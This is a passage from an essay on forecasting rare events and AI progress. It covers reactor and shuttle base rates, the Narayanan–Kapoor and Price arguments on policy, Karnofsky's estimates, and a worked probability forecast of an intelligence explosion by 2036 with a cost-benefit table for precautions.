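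The base rate of rocket failures was better evidence, and it was available beforehand. An official responsible for launch safety had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought special care might get the risk down to 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The managers had reasons to think the shuttle was safer than other rockets, but to justify their estimate they would have needed to explain why it was 4,000 times safer, and to allow for the chance that their explanation was wrong.

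Nuclear reactors are a less clear-cut case. In 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study*, a US government project led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. Power reactors worldwide have since run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. There have been three famous accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

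If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%, which casts some doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which makes five meltdowns in all, and the chance of five or more independent meltdowns would be only 0.4%. The Fukushima meltdowns weren't independent, because one tsunami knocked out all three reactors. Missing an event that hits several reactors at once is a separate kind of error, and an analyst who studies reactors one at a time can easily make it.

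Defenders of the 1975 figure can fairly answer that Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, not a Soviet design like Chernobyl's. The United States has had one partial meltdown at a large commercial plant in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the estimate implied about a 22% chance of at least one in that time. Even with half a century of data, whether the estimate failed depends on which reactors are counted.

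### AI forecasts that have resolved

More forecasts about AI can now be checked, and many people underestimated its progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had four near-term questions about AI, three on scores in standard tests and one on the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. The median forecast for the gold medal was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among specialists, but AI systems reached it in 2025.

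Forecasters don't always underestimate new technology. In the same tournament, both groups overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The four AI questions also provide less evidence than four independent tests would, because the same advances in large language models decided them all.

Newer panels seem to have repeated the error. In 2026, the institute wrote that recent test results suggested the median expert on its current panel was substantially underestimating progress. AI systems had already passed some of the levels that panel members expected for later years. Progress on tests is the easiest kind of AI progress to underestimate, because developers work hard on whatever people measure. A forecaster who expects her estimate to be too low should raise it, but how far depends on whether the question is about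 a test or about the wider world.

The best-known forecast on the other side predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. Early in 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the others were roughly on schedule.

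In the story, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028. But one year's ratio is weak evidence for the later pace, and a self-reinforcing process may not stay at a constant fraction of the predicted pace. The early chapters were also easier to get right because they describe faster versions of things that already existed, so their rough accuracy is weak evidence for the explosion in the later ones.

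Still, few forecasters on this subject have published claims that precise and then graded them. The result and the tournament together also show that shifting every AI forecast in the same direction would not correct them all. Moving each one a few months later would have made *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 more accurate, but the superforecasters' date for the gold medal less accurate.

### Medians that move

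The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since. In December 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its April model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because the length of tasks AI systems could complete was growing faster than the two had assumed.

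New evidence should move a forecast, and movement in both directions is a better sign than Kurzweil's steady retreat on life expectancy. But the changes show that the project's dates had little resilience. Anyone who quoted "2028" or "2032" without saying when the forecast was made and whose median it was could have been out of date within months.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, have moved even more abruptly. In the spring of 2022, after a run of new models from Google, OpenAI and DeepMind, the median date for a weak form of general AI came more than ten years closer in about two months. The median for a more demanding question, about the first general AI system, was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026.

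The second change moved the date later mostly because time had passed. The expected wait was between six and seven years on the first occasion and a little over six on the second. As with the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, when a date slips year after year, we can't tell from the date alone whether people are repeating a mistake or see a steady chance each year of an event that hasn't happened yet.

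Medians also exaggerate some changes of mind. Suppose a forecaster sees the same chance of an event every year and has a median five years away. Some bad news for AI then moves her median to eight years, and a newspaper reports a three-year delay. Her chance that the event happens within the first five years has only fallen from 50% to 35%, because

1 − 0.5^(5/8) = 0.35

A planner who was preparing for a 50% chance would still have most of the same preparations to make at 35%.

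## Writing the forecast, and what policy can rest on it

Nobody has a track record that shows they can forecast the singularity, so some critics conclude that governments should ignore probabilities for events like it. This is a strong argument against using a bare number to justify drastic laws, but a much weaker one against using a forecast that includes a definition of the event, the basis for the number and what would change it.

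### The case against using these numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately. But governments can limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, and they owe the public reasons for doing so. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability only by counting similar cases, using a theory or relying on judgement, and that none of these can justify a probability of human extinction from AI.

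Counting past cases works well for coin tosses and well enough for car insurance, where an estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts. The method is harder to apply in politics. A Greek exit from the euro would have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, and each class has its own base rate. Human extinction caused by AI has even less precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can learn nothing from extinct animals or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

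A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters often assume that human-level AI needs as much computing power as a brain, but this is a guess, and it can't be used to predict who would control the AI.

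The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI specialists' estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

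Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that no feasible track record could justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain her number. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their estimate, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with logarithmic scoring and a trillion with Brier scoring.

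These figures exaggerate the difficulty because they assume that the two people answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions obscures the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, they tie on every question with a true chance above 1%. About 1,000 questions with true chances spread between 0% and 1% would then be enough under either rule. A tournament of that size would be very large but possible. A better objection is that skill at judging rare events in politics and markets might not carry over to forecasting superhuman machines.

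Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. They deliberately don't examine reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the numbers.

### Replies

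The argument applies less to an intelligence explosion than to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and think that someone who has predicted earlier milestones well deserves some trust on later ones. They object that the milestones are often defined too weakly. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question required only good results in graduate exams.

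An intelligence explosion is harder to study than a milestone but easier to study than an extinction. Nobody has seen one, but researchers can track its early stages by measuring, for example, the pace of progress and the share of AI research that AI does. It is much harder to study what would happen to humanity afterwards.

A Metaculus employee published a reply to the essay, arguing that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor do come close to giving a number. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They answered that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism about technology, which implies a limit of about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000. That limit is a far clearer statement of their view than "negligible", a word they also use.

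The reply adds that governments must often plan for events with hardly any precedent, such as the use of nuclear weapons in war, and that numbers make changes of opinion visible. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 28 January 2022 it was 45%, when President Biden was calling an invasion a "distinct possibility". Sherman Kent had wanted to ban that phrase. By 11 February the forecast was 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports using numbers, though the forecasters had daily news about troop movements and a deadline about a year away.

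Numbers also expose mistakes. The reply imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. Such an attack would raise her estimate of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. But these figures contradict each other, because

1% × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

which is already ten times her total. If she really believes the other two figures, the attack can raise her estimate to 1 in 10,000 at most. Nobody could have found the contradiction if she had said "very unlikely" and "much more worried".

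In the most prominent comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader asks how, if nobody knows how large the risk is, they can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. The objection is right about whether restrictions are necessary, which depends on the size of the risk. It is less convincing about whether they would make things worse, because a doctor can know that a treatment is harmful without knowing how likely the patient is to have the disease.

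Another reader points out that the probability of a disaster depends on what people do about it. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and engineers were certain to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. A government therefore needs two estimates of the chance of disaster, one with a policy and one without it, rather than a single overall probability.

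### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A forecast that a very large harm may happen can therefore be reason enough to act, even if the harm probably won't happen.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, warned that the seals might fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. A serious chance of losing the crew was enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, and the engineers didn't need to show that the shuttle would probably explode.

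Price thinks the journal *Nature* made a similar mistake in 2023, when it told people in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that anyone who dismisses the people who fear one needs to be extremely sure, though he doesn't say those people are right. He suggests a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

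If the acceptable chance of a disaster should fall in proportion to the number of deaths, that limit of one in 10 million is far too high for human extinction. A crash might kill 150 people, and extinction would kill about 53 million times as many, so the limit would be around two in a quadrillion. The chance of a mistake in the safety argument is much larger than that, so nobody could show that any new technology is safe enough, and applying the principle strictly would forbid almost everything.

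In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a person can demand anything by claiming that a refusal carries a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about treating extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent every future life. On that view, any probability of extinction above zero outweighs all other concerns.

Price answers that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are very far from tiny. He is right about the probabilities people give, since even the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. But this won't persuade anyone who already distrusts those numbers.

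A better answer is that the size of a disaster doesn't by itself favour any particular action. Banning a technology also carries a small chance of disaster, such as a pandemic the technology would have helped to stop. Without evidence that one danger is more likely than the other, their size is no reason to choose the ban. Unlike the mugger, supporters of a ban also have to show that it would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks.

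Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. I think both can be right, because they are considering different actions. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on hospitals and courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it doesn't miss a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it doesn't convict the innocent. "May happen" is enough for a government to gather data or draw up emergency plans, as it would be for the emergency room, but forbidding people to do their work is more like a court's decision and needs stronger evidence.

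### How other people have stated the chance

Holden Karnofsky gives a probability of transformative AI for each of three dates. *Forecasting transformative AI* defines this as AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. *AI Timelines* compares his 2021 figures with other estimates. The "biological anchors" method estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain.

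| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | Over 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

The definitions differ slightly between rows, and as Karnofsky discloses, he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which produced many of the underlying reports.

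Three dates are more informative than a median alone. If we read "over 10%" as 10%, his figures imply that if the event hasn't happened by 2036, the chance that it happens in the next 24 years is 44%. If it still hasn't happened by 2060, the chance over the following 40 years is only 33%. So he expects the chance per year to be highest in the middle of the century.

He also separates the event from its consequences. If such AI arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. By 2100, that makes at least

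2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

for both. A reader who accepts the first number and rejects the second can say exactly where she disagrees.

Karnofsky also discusses how strong the evidence for such forecasts has to be before anyone should believe them. He thinks people who call a forecast "too wild" usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look very unlikely. For example, most founders who expect their company to be the next Google are wrong. For AI, a sceptic can say that only one century can be the most important in history. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance that this is the most important one looks tiny.

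He answers that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. If it is going to spread across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that any given century is the decisive one is about 1 in 1,000, which is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate. He adds that this century is unusual because economic growth over the past two centuries exceeds all earlier growth combined, and people have been trying to build AI for less than a century. Evidence can sometimes easily overcome a low starting probability. The chance that someone was born on a particular day of a century is 1 in 36,500, but a birth certificate is enough to establish it. The test is whether the evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. On that test, he takes one sceptical argument seriously. An economy about to be transformed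 should be speeding up, and it isn't, which makes him especially doubtful that the transformation will come before 2036.

Karnofsky (2022), in *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, goes further, saying he doesn't see how anyone could put the probability of transformative AI this century below about one third. That seems too strong, since someone unimpressed by the later evidence could reasonably stay near Davidson's central estimate of 20% by 2100, which has a range of 5% to 35%.

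Many people would rather wait for a large field of experts who agree, as there is on climate change. Karnofsky replies that there may not be time, and that publishing precise claims is the best way to attract people who can refute them. This is a good reason to publish numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers reliable.

Official reports are usually more guarded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, call it "plausible" that AI progress by 2030 will stall, slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. They illustrate these possibilities with scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each scenario has a historical parallel:

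| Scenario for 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Five decades of steady improvement in computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios have no probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues say there is little agreement among experts about which is most likely. This forecast can hardly be wrong, because the four scenarios cover almost everything that could happen. It may have been the most the contributors could agree on, given that Kapoor was in the writing group and the senior advisers included both Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton. A planner can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in all four.

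Bengio and colleagues do report numbers further on, from a pilot study. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Readers can learn from this conditional forecast what to watch for and how much it would change the estimate, which they can't learn from the word "plausible".

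Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. The second group applies the same principle as Price. The wording is fair to both groups, but readers can't tell from it whether "likely enough" means 10% or 1 in 10,000.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts the gap between AI that matches human geniuses and AI far beyond them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than 2 years, 50% that it lasts less than 10 and 75% that it lasts less than 50. Reporting only his median of ten years would leave out the 50% chance he gives to a gap either shorter than 2 years or longer than 50. He also lists reasons for a shorter gap (AI improving itself) and a longer one (new technology usually needs many people to tinker with the old). Turning the gap into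 a calendar date requires a separate forecast of when AI will reach genius level.

### A worked forecast

The forecast below is an example. Its steps are meant to be reused, but several of its numbers are judgements that another forecaster could reasonably change.

The forecaster starts by defining the event and the deadline. By the end of 2036, will there be a 12-month period in which the best AI systems improve as much as they would have in five years at the average pace of 2024 and 2025, mostly because AI systems are doing the research? She names an independent evaluator, such as METR, to judge this, and a panel to judge it instead if the usual measures of progress have stopped working by then. The question covers an intelligence explosion, not whether machines surpass people at everything or the world becomes unrecognisable.

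Next she collects some starting points. Laplace's rule gave 4% or 12% for ten years, depending on when the count began, and METR's evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic raised these to 11% and 30%. The pilot study adds two more:

| Starting point | Chance |
|---|---|
| Years since the start of industry, adjusted for METR's evidence | 11% |
| Years since the start of AI research, adjusted for METR's evidence | 30% |
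| Superforecasters in the pilot study | 8% |
| AI forecasting experts in the pilot study | 20% |

The pilot study asked about an easier event, a threefold speed-up instead of a fivefold one, but over a shorter period and before METR published its findings. She judges that these differences roughly cancel out. The average of the four figures is then

(11% + 30% + 8% + 20%) / 4 = 17.25%

or 17.3% to one decimal place. The decimal means nothing. If she had also tripled the odds in the pilot study to allow for METR's findings, the average would have been 26%.

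She then states a range of 5% to 45%, because the likelihood ratios she considered defensible for METR's evidence gave probabilities from 6% to 46%, and all four starting points fall between those figures. She explains that the range covers the probabilities she thinks a reasonable person could hold on the present evidence, and is not a confidence interval.

She rounds her central figure from 17.25% to 20%. Rounding even superforecasters' answers into about 11 bins caused no detectable loss of accuracy, so she can't justify steps finer than ten percentage points. She can defend choosing 20% over 5% or 50%, but not over 25%.

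This figure includes the chance that governments or companies slow AI research down, and she says so. Suppose she gives a major slowdown a 30% chance, and puts the chance of an explosion at 8% with one and 25% without. The total is

0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 25% = 19.9%

or about 20%. A government considering a slowdown needs the 8% and the 25% more than it needs the total.

She adds a word to the number for readers who prefer words, as in "unlikely (about 20%, or 1 in 5)". She also states that an explosion by 2036 may happen but probably won't.

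Finally, she says what would change her mind. If the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled again by the end of 2027, with no faster growth in computing power, the evidence for an explosion would be about three times as strong as it is now, and her 20% would become about 45%. If the pace fell back to its earlier rate, she would drop to about 8%. She checks that these movements balance. If she gives the second doubling a 15% chance and the fall a 25% chance, then her estimate if neither happens has to be about 19%, because

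0.15 × 45% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.6 × 19% ≈ 20%

She should also revise her forecast as time passes. If she spreads the 20% evenly over ten years, two years without an explosion or any other news would reduce it to about 17%.

Percentages work less well for small chances. For an explosion by the end of 2027, spreading the probability evenly would give about 2%. But the criterion requires five times the old pace for a whole year, and METR found only about twice the old pace at Anthropic, so she chooses 1 in 100. She adds that the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower, from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 300. On such questions she uses only steps like 1 in 30, 1 in 100, 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000, each about three times the next, because her evidence isn't precise enough to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 120.

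The finished forecast reads:

> An intelligence explosion by the end of 2036 is unlikely (about 20%, or 1 in 5), but likely enough to prepare for. Here, an intelligence explosion means 12 months in which AI improves as much as it would in five years at the average pace of 2024 and 2025, mostly because AI systems do the research. On present evidence, a reasonable person could put the chance between 5% and 45%. The estimate should rise to about 45% if the pace at Anthropic doubles again by the end of 2027 without faster growth in computing power, and drop to about 8% if the pace falls back to its earlier rate.

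A newspaper with room for only one line should keep the event, the date and the number, as in "about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2036".

### The same belief written four ways

The forecaster could have expressed the same belief in much less space:

| Version | What a reader learns | How it could turn out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The singularity may happen." | She doesn't think it is impossible | Only if someone proves it impossible |
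| "The chance of the singularity is 17.3%." | Her best guess, with a false impression of how exact it is | It can't, because it has no definition or deadline |
| "The chance is somewhere from 0% to 100%." | Nothing | It can't |
| The finished forecast | What she expects, by when, how firmly and what would change her mind | The event can be judged by 2037, and her promised changes by the end of 2027 |

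Adding a deadline and a definition would fix most of the problems with the second version. It would still mislead readers about how much she knows, but they could score it along with her other forecasts. These additions wouldn't fix the range from 0% to 100%, because it is consistent with every outcome and every piece of evidence.

One outcome can't prove the finished forecast wrong either, though her Brier score will be 0.04 if no explosion happens by the end of 2036 and 0.64 if one does. Readers can find other faults much sooner, by showing that a starting point was miscalculated or that the evidence rules out part of the range. She will also have broken her own rule if the pace doubles again in 2027 and she still says 20%.

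### Which policies it can support

An intelligence explosion need not be a disaster, so a planner has to add the chance that it goes badly. Suppose one explosion in 20 would lead to a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, about a year's output of the world economy. The chance of such a catastrophe by 2036 is then

20% × 1/20 = 1%

or 1 in 100. The 1 in 20 is even less certain than the 20%, so the planner allows for a factor of ten either way, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

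A precaution is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is greater than

cost / (share of the risk it removes × loss)

With invented costs and effects, three precautions have very different thresholds:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how much AI research AI does | $100 million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Emergency plans and outside inspectors | $5 billion | 1% | 1 in 200 |
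| Restricting AI research | $1 trillion | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The measurements are worth paying for anywhere in the planner's range. The emergency plans are worth paying for at her central estimate but not at the bottom of the range, and the restrictions would barely break even at the top. A more exact forecast wouldn't help with any of these decisions, since replacing 20% with 17.3% only changes the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 116.

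Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Measurements of automated research come close to meeting this standard, because better data would help economic planning even without an intelligence explosion. But the standard is stricter than it needs to be, since it would rule out a fire brigade because a brigade does almost nothing for a town that never has fires.

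The case for the restrictions depends as much on the share of the risk they remove as on the probability. If they removed half the risk instead of a tenth, they would be worth $1 trillion at any chance above 1 in 50, which is only twice the planner's central estimate. If they increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no probability could justify them, and a higher probability would make them a worse idea.
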